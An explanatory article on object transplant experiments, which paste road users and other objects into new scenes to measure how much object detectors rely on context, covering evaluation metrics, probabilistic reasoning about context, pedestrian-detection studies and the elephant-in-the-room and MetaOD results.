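# Object transplant experiments and the context dependence of road-user detectors

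## What is an object transplant experiment?

An object transplant experiment tests how much an object detector depends on an object's surroundings. A detector is a program that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and names its class. Researchers cut an object out of a photograph, paste it into another photograph or elsewhere in the same one, and compare the detector's output before and after. Vehicles with driver-assistance or self-driving functions use detectors to find road users, which include pedestrians, cyclists, other riders and vehicles on or near a road. In most of the photographs detectors learn from, pedestrians walk on sidewalks and cars drive on roads, so a detector may come to rely on the place as well as on the person or the car. A transplant changes the place while keeping the person or car the same. The name goes back to Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018),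 in *The Elephant in the Room*, who pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room.

Suppose someone cuts a walking woman out of a street photograph, following her outline, and pastes her into three new images: on a crosswalk, in the middle lane of a motorway, and halfway up a clear sky. Under the usual scoring rules, a detector should draw one box fitted to her outline and label it "person" in all three. People in the car would want the same output for the crosswalk and the motorway. But in real traffic, a person-shaped patch high above a road is probably a figure on a billboard, and a car that braked for it would drive worse. A low score for the sky image counts as an error only because of the test's scoring rules, which matters when interpreting studies that report how badly detectors do on absurd images.

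### What a detector puts out

A detector takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with the coordinates of a box, a class and a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1. Many scores are low, so the user picks a threshold and discards every detection below it. The threshold varies between studies. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), a benchmark for measuring the effect of context on detectors, uses 0.25, while Rosenfeld and colleagues show only detections above 0.5 in the pictures they discuss. An object with a score of 0.4 therefore counts as detected in the first study but not in the second.

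Evaluators decide whether a predicted box has found a real object by computing its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size that is 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together they cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.33. Evaluators commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5, so only the first predicted box would count as valid.

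Suppose a photograph contains four pedestrians and a detector returns six boxes. The two with the highest scores, 0.92 and 0.88, lie on a signpost and a litter bin. The other four each fit a different pedestrian, with scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.25 removes the last box and leaves five. The boxes on the signpost and the bin are false positives, detections where no such object exists. The pedestrian whose box was removed is a miss, also called a false negative. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Precision is the share of remaining boxes that are correct, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60.

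Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall into one number. Evaluators go through the detector's boxes from the highest score to the lowest and record precision and recall after each one. For each level of recall, they take the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or a higher one, then average these values. In the example, the best precision is 0.60 up to a recall of 0.75 and zero beyond that, because the detector never reaches a higher recall. AP is therefore 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. On COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, evaluators sample 101 recall levels and repeat the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, according to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023).

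AP has a weakness that matters a good deal for transplant experiments. Put the same four pedestrians in front of a different background, and suppose that the detector no longer puts a box on the signpost or the bin, but also puts none on the pedestrian who scored 0.40:

| | Original background | New background |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes above the threshold | 5 | 2 |
| False positives | 2 | 0 |
| Misses | 1 | 2 |
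| Recall | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| AP | 0.45 | 0.50 |

AP has gone up even though the number of missed pedestrians has doubled. Zlotnikov and colleagues warn that AP can hide a substantial loss of recall, so they also report misses, false positives and the total number of predictions. For a vehicle, the missed pedestrians are the most important of these results.

They also separate objects whose candidates score below the detection threshold from objects that have no candidate. A candidate is a predicted box that overlaps the object sufficiently, whatever its confidence. In the original photograph, the fourth pedestrian has a candidate with a score of 0.15, so a lower threshold would recover her. The pedestrian who scored 0.40 has no box at all in front of the new background, so changing the threshold would not recover him.

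### Three parts of context

In these experiments, context means everything in the scene except the object itself. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, lists several competing definitions, some broad enough to include the season, the temperature and even the object's appearance. Transplant experiments need the narrow definition because they hold the object fixed while changing its context, which is impossible if the object is part of that context.

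An object's context includes the objects near it. A person above two wheels is likely to be a cyclist, and a small dark shape in a queue of cars is likely to be another car. Co-occurrence is how often two objects appear together in the training images. *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors (2021)* gives some direct evidence that detectors learn co-occurrence. The study worked backwards from trained detectors to generate images that make them detect a chosen object. Other objects also appeared in these images, in their usual positions around the chosen one.

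Another part of an object's context is the surface under it and its position in the scene. A cyclist's wheels touch the asphalt, and the cyclist's size and height in the picture fit the distance. If the cyclist is moved up half a metre, the neighbouring objects and nearly all of the background stay the same, but nothing supports the bicycle. Jamali and colleagues trace the idea to Biederman's 1982 research, which distinguished five relations between an object and its surroundings: how likely the object is to appear in the scene, where it usually sits, whether it blocks the view of what lies behind it, whether something supports it, and whether its size is right relative to other things. One of these relations can change without affecting the others.

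Background texture, the look of the pixels around the object, is also part of the context. It can change while the pedestrian and the location stay the same, as when a road crew replaces dark asphalt with pale concrete. Some of this texture always falls inside the detector's box, because a rectangular box doesn't follow a person's outline. The effects of texture are hard to interpret. A dark coat on dark asphalt is hard for anybody to see, and a detector may miss it only because the contrast is low. The surroundings would then have changed the output, but this would not show whether the detector has learned to associate pedestrians with some places and not others.

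Moving a pedestrian from a sidewalk to a motorway replaces the other pedestrians with lorries, removes the kerb and changes the surface, all at once. One such transplant can show that context affects a detector, but not which part of the context is responsible for the effect.

### Holding the object fixed

An object transplant experiment is a controlled experiment in which researchers place the same object in a different context. They run the same detector on the original and edited images and compare the boxes, classes and scores. Because the object's pixels are identical in both, any difference in the output comes from the context, provided that the editing added nothing else, and this difference is context dependence in the strict sense.

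Zlotnikov and colleagues move a single object within its own photograph and fill the hole with LaMa, an inpainting program that generates matching background. They discard cases in which the object would run over the edge of the picture or cover something else. To give objects a new background, they use scenes from Places365, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene type. They keep only scenes without any detectable object, so that a detection in the finished image can't come from an unlabelled object already in the scene. They then blend the objects in.

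The experimenters also rotate and shrink objects and count this as a change of context, which is harder to accept. A pedestrian shrunk to half its height has a quarter of the pixels, and they suspect that lost detail explains part of the drop in detection. Moving an object without resizing or rotating it is a cleaner test of context dependence.

Most of the difficulty comes from the editing. A pasted object can have an unnaturally sharp edge, light from the wrong side, or the wrong scale, and any of these artefacts may change the output by itself. Results from *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) give a sense of how large the problem is. The study tested several models on an older set of cut-and-paste images with 55 classes of object. The models received each object's location and only had to name it, so the results concern recognition rather than detection, and they are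 not specific to road users. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector adapted to the task, correctly named 71.5% of the largest objects in their normal context. Its accuracy was 64.3% when the object was pasted into a scene that suited it and 55.0% when the scene did not suit it.

The first and last figures differ by 16.5 percentage points, but 7.2 of those points are already lost in the suitable scene, so the full difference overstates the effect of a mismatch between object and scene. For the smallest objects the three figures are 24.9%, 10.9% and 5.9%, so 14 of the 19 points are lost without any mismatch. The loss in a suitable scene is not necessarily all artefact. Bomatter and colleagues mention unnatural boundaries and wrong relative sizes, but also cues specific to the original photograph, which a new scene lacks even if it is of the right kind. Still, the fair comparison is between two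 pasted images, so the image of the woman on a crosswalk should be a transplant too, onto a crosswalk other than her own.

Researchers can also repeat the experiment with several blending methods to see whether the result holds, or build the scene in a 3D simulator, where no object has to be cut out. Bomatter and colleagues used a simulator to raise a mug 25 centimetres off its table and to put a microwave in a bathroom, leaving the rest of the room unchanged. However, simulated images look synthetic. A third option is to find unedited photographs of objects in unusual places. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) calls these "hard positives" and presents an automatic way of finding them, for example pictures of a car in which little or no road is visible. Such photographs have no editing artefacts, but the comparison is no longer controlled, because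 the car without a road is a different car from the one with a road and is perhaps smaller or seen from a stranger angle.

In the other family of experiments, removal, the road user stays in place and the experimenter deletes, masks or paints over some of the surroundings: the sidewalk, the neighbouring cars, or in the extreme case everything else, leaving the object on plain grey. Removal tests whether a detector needs a particular part of the right surroundings, while a transplant tests whether it copes with an object in the wrong ones. A transplant takes away helpful cues and also adds misleading ones. In the cut-and-paste images, Faster R-CNN named 64.6% of the largest objects with minimal context and 55.0% in an unsuitable scene, while human participants dropped from 77.4% to 59.0%. The unsuitable scene was the worse condition for Faster R-CNN at three of the four object sizes and for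 humans at all four. A detector could therefore pass a removal test and fail a transplant, so neither result can substitute for the other.

### Impossible places and rare ones

A car in the sky is practically impossible, but people do occasionally appear on motorways, often in serious danger. More than 1,100 pedestrians died on US freeways and interstates in 2024, 15% of all pedestrian deaths, according to *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026), a release from the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA). It mentions stranded motorists who leave their vehicles, first responders and tow-truck drivers. The European Commission's *Facts and Figures Motorways* (2022) puts pedestrians at 11% of deaths on EU motorways, where they are not allowed. The GHSA's full report, *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), counts 4,170 crashes over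 five years involving pedestrians crossing expressways. The fatality rate was 56.7%, compared with about 10% for all US pedestrian crashes in 2024.

These figures describe where people die, not how often a camera passes someone on a motorway or how well detectors work. But they show that "unusual" has to mean unusual in the training images. GHSA also reports that 62.2% of US pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened where there was no sidewalk, so a pedestrian without a sidewalk is ordinary on American roads, even if rare in a given set of training images.

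A detector that misses a person in an impossible place may still find one in a place that is only rare. The woman in the sky violates several of Biederman's relations at once, because people do not occur there, nothing supports her, and her size fits no plausible distance. If she is edited onto the motorway properly, only the first of these is in question. She stands on a surface at a believable height in the frame, and the asphalt behind her looks much like the asphalt of the city streets where the detector learned to find people. The household simulations suggest that this difference is large. In people and in the model that Bomatter and colleagues built, recognition fell when an object was either unsupported or in an unlikely location, and people's accuracy fell much further when it was both.

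A successful detection also supports only a weak inference. If a detector boxes the woman in the sky, it can detect a person without a road, at least in good light, when the figure is sharp and fully visible against a plain background. In 2024, 76.5% of US pedestrian deaths with known lighting happened after dark. A stranded driver at night, half hidden by an open car door, differs from the cut-out in lighting and visibility as well as location, so an experimenter testing that case would have to start with a picture of such a driver.

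## Why do detectors use the surroundings, and when does that help?

Detectors learn to use the surroundings rather than being programmed to. Their design lets pixels outside an object influence its score, and training strengthens whatever influence reduces errors on the training images. The surroundings help with detecting small, blurred or half-hidden road users, but relying on them is much harder to justify when the road user is large and sharp in the image.

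### How the surroundings reach the score

Most detectors contain a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each value depends on a small patch of the layer below, often 3 by 3 values. The area of the image that can influence a value is its receptive field. With 3 by 3 patches, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 by 5 in the second, because neighboring patches overlap. Pooling layers, which halve the resolution, make the receptive field widen twice as fast in later layers.

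*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) adapts Faster R-CNN into a pedestrian detector that contains a network called VGG16. In its standard form, VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers with four pooling layers between them, which give each final output a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels, the area of the image that can affect it. The usual pedestrian in Caltech, a benchmark of driving video, is 80 pixels high and 40 wide, and fills about 8% of that area. The other 92% is surroundings, although pixels near the centre have more paths to the output and usually count for more.

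The box around an object also contains some of its surroundings, and Faster R-CNN classifies the whole rectangle. CityPersons is a set of pedestrian boxes for street photographs from 27 cities. Its annotators drew a line from the top of each pedestrian's head to the midpoint between the feet, and the width of the box was always 0.41 times its height. The box covers the whole body even where something hides part of it. Fewer than 30% of the pedestrians are fully visible, so most of the regions that a network learns to classify as pedestrians include part of a car, another person or some other object in front.

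In recognition tests by Bomatter and colleagues, DenseNet received only the cropped object and a few pixels around it. It correctly identified 67.2% of the largest objects when they were pasted into a suitable scene and 63.5% in an unsuitable one, a gap of 3.7 points that is not much larger than the statistical error. For Faster R-CNN, which also uses the rest of the image, the gap was 9.3 points. The two networks differ in other ways, but this rough comparison suggests that most of the scene's effect comes from beyond the pixels in and right around the box.

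Transformer detectors can use context at any distance from the object. They represent the image as a set of patches, each with its own vector of numbers. To update the vector of a possible object, an attention layer compares it with every patch, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the patches' contributions using those weights. A kerb at the far edge of the picture can therefore affect a pedestrian's score as directly as the pavement at her feet. In CRTNet, which Bomatter and colleagues built, six successive attention layers each compare the object with 49 patches covering the whole image.

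None of these designs forces a network to rely on the surroundings, because it could learn weights close to zero for everything outside the person. But training does not push it to do so if the surroundings predict the right answer in nearly every training image.

### Evidence from the object and evidence from the scene

Probability theory describes what an ideal detector would do with the surroundings. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, use a formula from earlier work on context. O is the object, F stands for the features of the object itself and B for those of the background:

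P(O | F, B) = P(F | O, B) × P(O | B) / P(F | B)

The left side is the probability that the object is, say, a pedestrian, given everything in the image. P(F | O, B) is the probability that a pedestrian in this place would look like this. P(O | B) is the probability that a pedestrian is in this place, before looking at the object. P(F | B) is the same for every class, so it drops out when a detector compares two classes.

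A blurred upright shape could be a pedestrian or a pole. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2017) point out in *What Can Help Pedestrian Detection?* that pedestrians smaller than about 20 by 40 pixels look very much like traffic signs and pillar boxes, even to people. To use invented numbers, suppose the shape fits a pedestrian 1.5 times as well as it fits a pole, and the training images contain four pedestrians for every pole on sidewalks but one pedestrian for every 50 poles beside motorways. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 6 to 1 that the shape is a pedestrian on a sidewalk, and about 33 to 1 that it is a pole beside a motorway. A sharp figure that fits a pedestrian 1,000 times as well as a pole is probably a pedestrian in either place, with odds of 4,000 to 1 on a sidewalk and 20 to 1 beside a motorway.

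| | Sidewalk | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians to poles in the training images | 4 to 1 | 1 to 50 |
| Blurred shape: odds of pedestrian to pole | 6 to 1 | 3 to 100 |
| Blurred shape: probability of pedestrian | 86% | 3% |
| Sharp figure: odds of pedestrian to pole | 4,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Sharp figure: probability of pedestrian | over 99.9% | 95% |

The best label for the blurred shape is "pedestrian" on the sidewalk and "pole" on the motorway, even though its pixels are identical in both places. The best label for the sharp figure is "pedestrian" in both. Moving either one to the motorway divides the odds that it is a pedestrian by 200, but the sharp figure's appearance is strong enough evidence to outweigh this. An ideal detector would therefore rely heavily on context for blurred objects and very little for clear ones.

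This ideal depends on the ratio in the training images matching the ratio on real roads. If nobody photographed pedestrians on motorways, the ratio is zero, and no evidence from the object can make up for it. The method in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (King, Leeds and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. It multiplies a detector's score for each grocery item by the item's frequency in that type of scene. The paper's table gives soymilk cartons a frequency of 0% on counters and in cupboards, so a soymilk carton on a counter scores below any other candidate that has appeared there, however clear the picture. A neural network doesn't store a table of exact zeros, but a place missing from its training images may have a similar effect.

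The method also leaves out a step in the exact calculation, which would divide by how common an item is overall. The detector's score already reflects that frequency, so without the division it counts twice. If the detector has picked up the scene through its receptive field, the scene counts twice as well.

### Does a network learn the road first?

Son and colleagues also suggest how the dependence arises during training. In Cityscapes, the street photographs on which CityPersons is based, road takes up more pixels than anything else. It is also simple, with much the same colour and shape from one image to the next, while cars vary a lot. A network should therefore learn the road earlier and more easily than the car, and so learn what cars look like on roads more readily than what lies around a car. Deeper layers then mix road and car further, because their receptive fields cover both. On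 this account, a detector fails when the road changes because the road was part of what it had learned about cars.

The argument is plausible, but the formulas don't establish it. The probability of seeing a car and a road together is the same whether one starts from the road or from the car, so only experiments on training can show which a network learns first. Son and colleagues test fully trained detectors by deleting parts of the background and counting the detections that change. Their method can show that an association exists but not when it formed.

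They also did not statistically test the link between pixel share and context dependence, as they acknowledge. Road dominates both the pixels and the associations in Cityscapes, but in Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated driving scenes, objects depend on sky and buildings, which do not dominate the pixels. Sky is also at least as uniform as road, yet removing it from Cityscapes images hurt detection less than removing road did. Cars touch the road but not the sky, and this contact may matter more than how many pixels road or sky fills.

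### What context has gained in pedestrian detection

Before neural networks took over, most pedestrian detectors scored a small window using only the pixels inside it. Researchers had to add context deliberately, so the older literature is a good place to measure how much context helps. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to find. The miss rate depends on the detector's score threshold, so the Caltech benchmark averages it, on a logarithmic scale, over thresholds that produce between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image.

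*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 40 detectors on the Caltech dataset. Some used context, in the form of the position of the ground, a car detector, or typical arrangements of people. Context lowered the miss rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. Adding a method that looked for pairs of people improved even the best detectors by 2 to 5 points.

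In the review, adding better image features, motion between frames and pairs of people to one detector lowered its miss rate by 3, 7 and 5 points separately and by 12 points together, so the context from pairs of people mostly supplied information that the other two did not. The combined detector had a miss rate of 22.5%, compared with 95% for the 2003 detector at the start of the comparison. Context therefore contributed a small part of the decade's progress, and the review concludes that most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere.

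The *CityPersons* experiments brought the idea to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues used a separate network to label each pixel as road, sidewalk, person and so on, then fed these maps to Faster R-CNN alongside the photograph. They describe the improvement for small persons as promising. The Papers with Code leaderboard *Pedestrian Detection on CityPersons* lists a miss rate on small pedestrians of 25.6% without the maps and 22.6% with them. In the *CityPersons* paper, doubling the size of the input images had already improved results on Caltech by 3.7 points.

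Mao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on KITTI, another driving benchmark, and broke the result down by the height of the pedestrian. They compared recall at a precision of 70%:

| Height of pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | With the pixel maps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 pixels | 21.3% | 35.6% |
| 80 to 160 pixels | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Over 160 pixels | 96.8% | 96.8% |

Nearly all the gain is in the smallest group, as the probabilistic account predicts. Context accounts for only part of the gain, though, because the maps also mark which pixels probably belong to a person, which is additional evidence about the object itself.

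Another result from Mao and colleagues complicates the weak-evidence explanation. They blurred the maps until only the rough layout of the scene remained. At the original image size, these maps raised average precision by 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 for a control that received the photograph twice. When the input was doubled in size, the gain from the blurred maps fell to 0.1. Enlarging a photograph adds no information, so context was partly making up for the network's poor use of the pixels it already had. A detector that handles small objects better should therefore need context less.

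Occlusion also weakens the evidence, because even when the visible part of an object is sharp, the rest is hidden. King and colleagues studied groceries and litter, not road users, and their grocery test set has only 500 images from one home. They trained a separate copy of the detector YOLOv3 for each type of scene and used the copy that matched each image's scene, which raised both precision and recall from 70.3% to 85.5%. A simpler method, multiplying scores by scene frequencies, raised both to only 71.0%.

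The simpler method did better, 57.4% against 51.1%, when the detector had trained only on unobstructed items. But adding obstructed items to the training set, without any scene information, raised the same detector from 51.1% to 79.2%. On litter, multiplying by scene frequencies slightly lowered the total, from 29.7% to 28.6%. Plastic bags make up 25% to 32% of the litter on pavement, vegetation and sand, so knowing the scene does little to identify the object. The remaining grocery errors were mostly confusions between items from the same scene, where context can't help. For road users, this would mean that the sidewalk helps distinguish a pedestrian from a pole only if sidewalks have many more of one than the other.

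### People use context too

People also use context to identify objects, which suggests that context dependence is not simply a defect of neural networks. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman ran ten experiments with 80 participants each, using 2,259 photographs of 55 kinds of everyday object. Participants saw a box marking where the object would appear, then saw the picture for a fifth of a second, and typed one word naming the object.

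When people could see only the object's own rectangle, they named 14% of the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels) and 67% of the largest (224 to 288 pixels). Showing the whole photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by only 1.1 for the largest. Moderately blurring everything except the object made no measurable difference, and neither did cutting the picture into four large pieces and shuffling them. When the experimenters replaced the surroundings with a texture that had the same low-level statistics but no recognisable content, people did slightly worse than with no surroundings at all. This suggests that people use the layout and meaning of a scene rather than the look of the pixels next to the object.

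Bomatter and colleagues later compared people and models on the same photographs and reported slightly different figures for people. The table shows percentage-point differences calculated from their results. The "real scene" rows show the gain from seeing the original photograph instead of only the object's rectangle. The "suitable scene" rows compare objects pasted into suitable and unsuitable scenes.

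| | 16–32 px | 56–72 px | 112–144 px | 224–288 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: real scene over none | 45.9 | 27.9 | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| People: suitable scene over unsuitable | 12.9 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 11.7 |
| Faster R-CNN: real scene over none | 17.7 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN: suitable scene over unsuitable | 5.0 | 7.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 |

The real scene helps people steadily less as objects get larger, but an unsuitable scene still reduces their recognition of the largest objects by 11.7 points. Faster R-CNN loses a similar amount at that size. An unsuitable scene has little effect on people's recognition of the smallest objects, partly because they recognise few of these once they are pasted into any scene.

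In their simulated homes, Bomatter and colleagues also enlarged objects to two, three or four times their normal size and left the rest of the room unchanged. People recognised the enlarged objects less accurately, although bigger objects are normally easier to recognise. Participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second, and a driver who can look again may recover from such an error. The models' training also differed from the participants' experience, as the paper notes, so the patterns are more comparable than the absolute scores. Across twelve conditions in the simulated homes, people's accuracy correlated with Faster R-CNN's at 0.73 and with CRTNet's at 0.89.

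### Sound inference or a fault?

One view is that relying on context is sound inference. When an object is only a few dozen blurred pixels, a detector has to use something else, and the surroundings usually indicate the right answer. The gains for small pedestrians support this view, as does the fact that people also rely on context. The opposing view is that context becomes a fault when it overrides clear evidence from the object, because a clearly visible person should be recognised in any setting. On both views, "pole" can be a reasonable label for the blurred shape on the motorway. They differ only on objects that the detector should recognise without help.

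The first position is weaker for driving than it looks, even for blurred shapes. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 80 pixels high at about 21 metres, a distance a car at 100 km/h covers in less than 0.8 seconds. On a motorway, a detector therefore has to find people while they are still small in the image, which is when it relies most on context. Even a 3% chance of a person in the lane may be enough reason to slow down, so acting on the most probable label, such as "pole", can be the wrong choice.

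A designer can try to make a detector rely less on the scene when it is confident about the object. CRTNet makes one prediction from the object alone and another that includes the scene, then estimates its confidence p in the object-only prediction. The final answer is p times the object-only prediction plus (1 − p) times the other. CRTNet still scored 21.3 points lower on the largest objects when they were pasted into an unsuitable scene rather than a suitable one, more than twice the drop for Faster R-CNN. This is probably because CRTNet trained on ordinary photographs, where the scene almost always suits the object and relying on it rarely causes errors. A version that used only the object did slightly better in some unusual scenes but lost the benefit of normal ones.

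These losses on large objects are evidence that some context dependence is not sound inference. However, the models that showed them had to name everyday objects at a known location, and misnaming an object is a different error from failing to detect it. To settle the question for road users, an experimenter would start with sharp, unobstructed pedestrians and cyclists taller than 160 pixels that the detector finds with high confidence both on plain grey and when transplanted onto an ordinary street. The experimenter would then transplant the same figures into unusual but physically possible places, at the right scale and with the same blending.

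If the detector still finds nearly all the figures and misses only small or blurred ones, it is using context about as an ideal detector would. If it often misses large ones, the scene is overriding evidence that the detector demonstrably has. A stricter test would also compare the size of the effect. In the worked example, the motorway divided the odds by 200 for both the blurred and the sharp figure, so a scene that lowers the odds far more for sharp figures than for blurred ones would not fit the inference account. Detector scores are often poor estimates of probability, so they would need to be calibrated before this comparison.

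## What happens when an object is pasted where it does not belong?

A detector may miss the pasted object, misclassify it, or change its output for other objects in the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed all of these failures in 2018, and software testers later produced tens of thousands of errors with a similar method. It is much less clear how many of these errors come from the unusual surroundings. Cutting and pasting leaves traces that can cause errors on their own, and the best-known statistics count changes to the other objects, not misses of the pasted one.

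### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld and colleagues started with a living-room photograph from COCO. Faster R-CNN, using a large network called NASNet, correctly found several objects in it, including a person, a couch, a chair and some books. The researchers then cut an elephant out of another photograph, following the outline that COCO stores for each labelled object, and pasted it without blending at a series of positions in the room.

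In five of the illustrated positions, the detector put no box on the elephant. In others it found the elephant, but its confidence changed sharply from one position to the next. In one position it labelled the elephant "chair", and Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* reported that it sometimes labelled it "sheep". Most surprisingly, the elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not touch. The detector no longer found a cup and some books, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

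The detector processed single still images, and the elephant was always in the same image as the objects that disappeared. The experiment therefore doesn't support Quanta Magazine's suggestion that a self-driving car might miss a pedestrian because it had passed a turkey a second earlier.

Rosenfeld and colleagues admit that an elephant in a living room is a contrived example, so they also drew random pairs of COCO images, took a random object from one and slid it across the other in steps of 10 pixels. This produced about a thousand test images per pair. They left out objects too large to move far and objects too small to have distinguishing features, although context matters most for the small ones. In one pair, they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs on a table. The detector found the keyboard with high confidence, but at various keyboard positions it also labelled a half-covered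 hot dog "sandwich" and "doughnut", another hot dog "teddy bear", and the area under the table "couch".

The illustrated examples come from test images that ranked highly for the number of new classes in the output, so they show possible failures rather than typical results.

The five detectors in the main experiments are also old, dating from 2018 or earlier, and their average precision on COCO ranged from 0.21 to 0.43. The best of them needed 1.83 seconds per image on the graphics card used for the tests, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres. That model was too slow for use in a vehicle, and the error rates should not be read as those of a current detector.

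### Duplicates from the same photograph

One objection is that a network can't be expected to handle an elephant among books if its training images never contained both. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't think a detector should need to see every pair of classes together, but they also tried copying an object and pasting it elsewhere in the same photograph. The copy comes from the same camera, matches the scene in sharpness and roughly in lighting, and belongs to a class that already occurs there.

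Errors still appeared in the four randomly picked photographs shown. A cow's foot was labeled a "remote" when it was near a television, and the bottom of a plant was labeled a "handbag" or a "cup" when the plant was partly hidden and near a person's hand. These errors fit the probabilistic account of context quite well, because the visible part of a mostly hidden plant is weak evidence of what the object is, and a small object next to a hand often is a cup. The errors are poor evidence that context overrides a clear view of an object.

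### The cat that became a zebra

Another test, on YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018, tried to find out which pixels cause a wrong label. A partly visible cat in one picture came out as a zebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues then deleted parts of the picture and ran the detector again:

| Pixels given to the detector | Label |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | Zebra |
| Everything outside the box set to zero | Zebra |
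| Everything except the cat set to zero | Cat |
| The cat, with random noise outside the box | Dog |

Removing the scene outside the box did not correct the error, but removing the background inside the box did, so that background was contributing to the wrong label. The random noise outside the box then caused a new error.

The last row is the most useful for interpreting transplants. The network is unlikely to have learned to associate dogs with random noise, so the noise probably produced unfamiliar values in its layers that mixed with the values from the cat. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this feature interference and suspect that it causes most of their results. If they are right, a wrong label after a transplant shows that pixels outside the object affect the output, but not that the detector has learned where cats or pedestrians belong. Those two kinds of context dependence would need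 different remedies. However, this is one picture of one cat, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### How often did the other objects change?

To go beyond examples, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and slid an object across each in steps of 5 pixels. At every position they compared the detector's output with its output for the original image. They paired boxes of the same class from the two outputs so that the total overlap was as large as possible, and calculated a matching score:

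S = (sum of the IoUs of the paired boxes) / max(N_after − 1, N_before)

N_before is the number of detections in the original image, and N_after is the number in the edited one. Subtracting 1 accounts for the pasted object, so that detecting the elephant doesn't lower the score.

Suppose the detector finds four objects in the original image. After the transplant it finds the elephant and three of the four objects, with overlaps of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9. N_after is 4, or 3 without the elephant, so the denominator is the larger of 3 and 4, and the score is 2.85/4 = 0.71. A position counts as affected only if its score falls below a threshold. This one is affected at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.7 or 0.5, even though the detector no longer finds one of the objects. If that object was a pedestrian, a threshold of 0.5 is far too low.

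These are the average percentages of positions affected:

| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, ignoring class | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| No object more than 20% covered | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| No object covered at all | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object changed the other detections in 20.6% of positions, but in only 4.5% when it covered none of them. Much of the difference may not be error. If the elephant stands in front of the cup, a correct detector should stop reporting the cup, and if it hides half the couch, the couch's box should shrink to the visible half. The score counts both changes as errors. The bottom row, which excludes overlap, is therefore the fairer measure of effects at a distance.

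Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest how covering one object could affect the detection of another further away. A detector usually generates several overlapping boxes for each object, and non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it. If the elephant hides part of the cup and the cup's box disappears, a box that the cup's box had suppressed may reappear and suppress others in turn, spreading the effect across the picture. This chain starts only when an object is covered, so it explains the bottom row poorly, and wide receptive fields are a better explanation.

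The 4.5% is an estimate of how often an out-of-place object disturbs the detection of things around it. None of these figures measures how often the detector misses the pasted object itself. If the detector finds all four original objects as before but misses the elephant, N_after and the denominator are both 4 and the score is a perfect 1.0. A detector that missed every elephant could therefore have a row of zeros in the table. The paper gives examples of such misses but no rate, so readers can't use it to estimate how often a detector would miss a person in an unusual place.

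### Adding one more ordinary object

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, turned this side effect into an automatic test. Their program, MetaOD, uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for cases where the tester doesn't know the right answer for an input but knows how the answers for two inputs should be related. Adding an object to a picture without covering anything should not change the detector's output for everything else. The tester can therefore check the detector without labels by running it on the picture with and without the added object.

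MetaOD collects objects by using a segmentation program called YOLACT to outline every object in a set of photographs. It cuts the objects out and discards the smallest 90% of each class, many of which are blurred or fragmentary. For a given background picture, it then chooses an object from a class already present. If the picture contains birds, for example, it picks the cut-out bird whose pixels are most similar on average to those of the birds in the picture, and resizes it to their average size.

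MetaOD inserts the new object close to an existing one but never on top of it, ten times for each object that the detector found in the original image. When a position causes an error, MetaOD moves the object towards the middle of the group and checks whether the error persists. To find errors, it deletes the detection of the inserted object from the output and calculates the average precision (AP) of the remaining detections, treating the original detections as the truth. Any AP below 1 counts as an error, although small shifts of a box don't matter.

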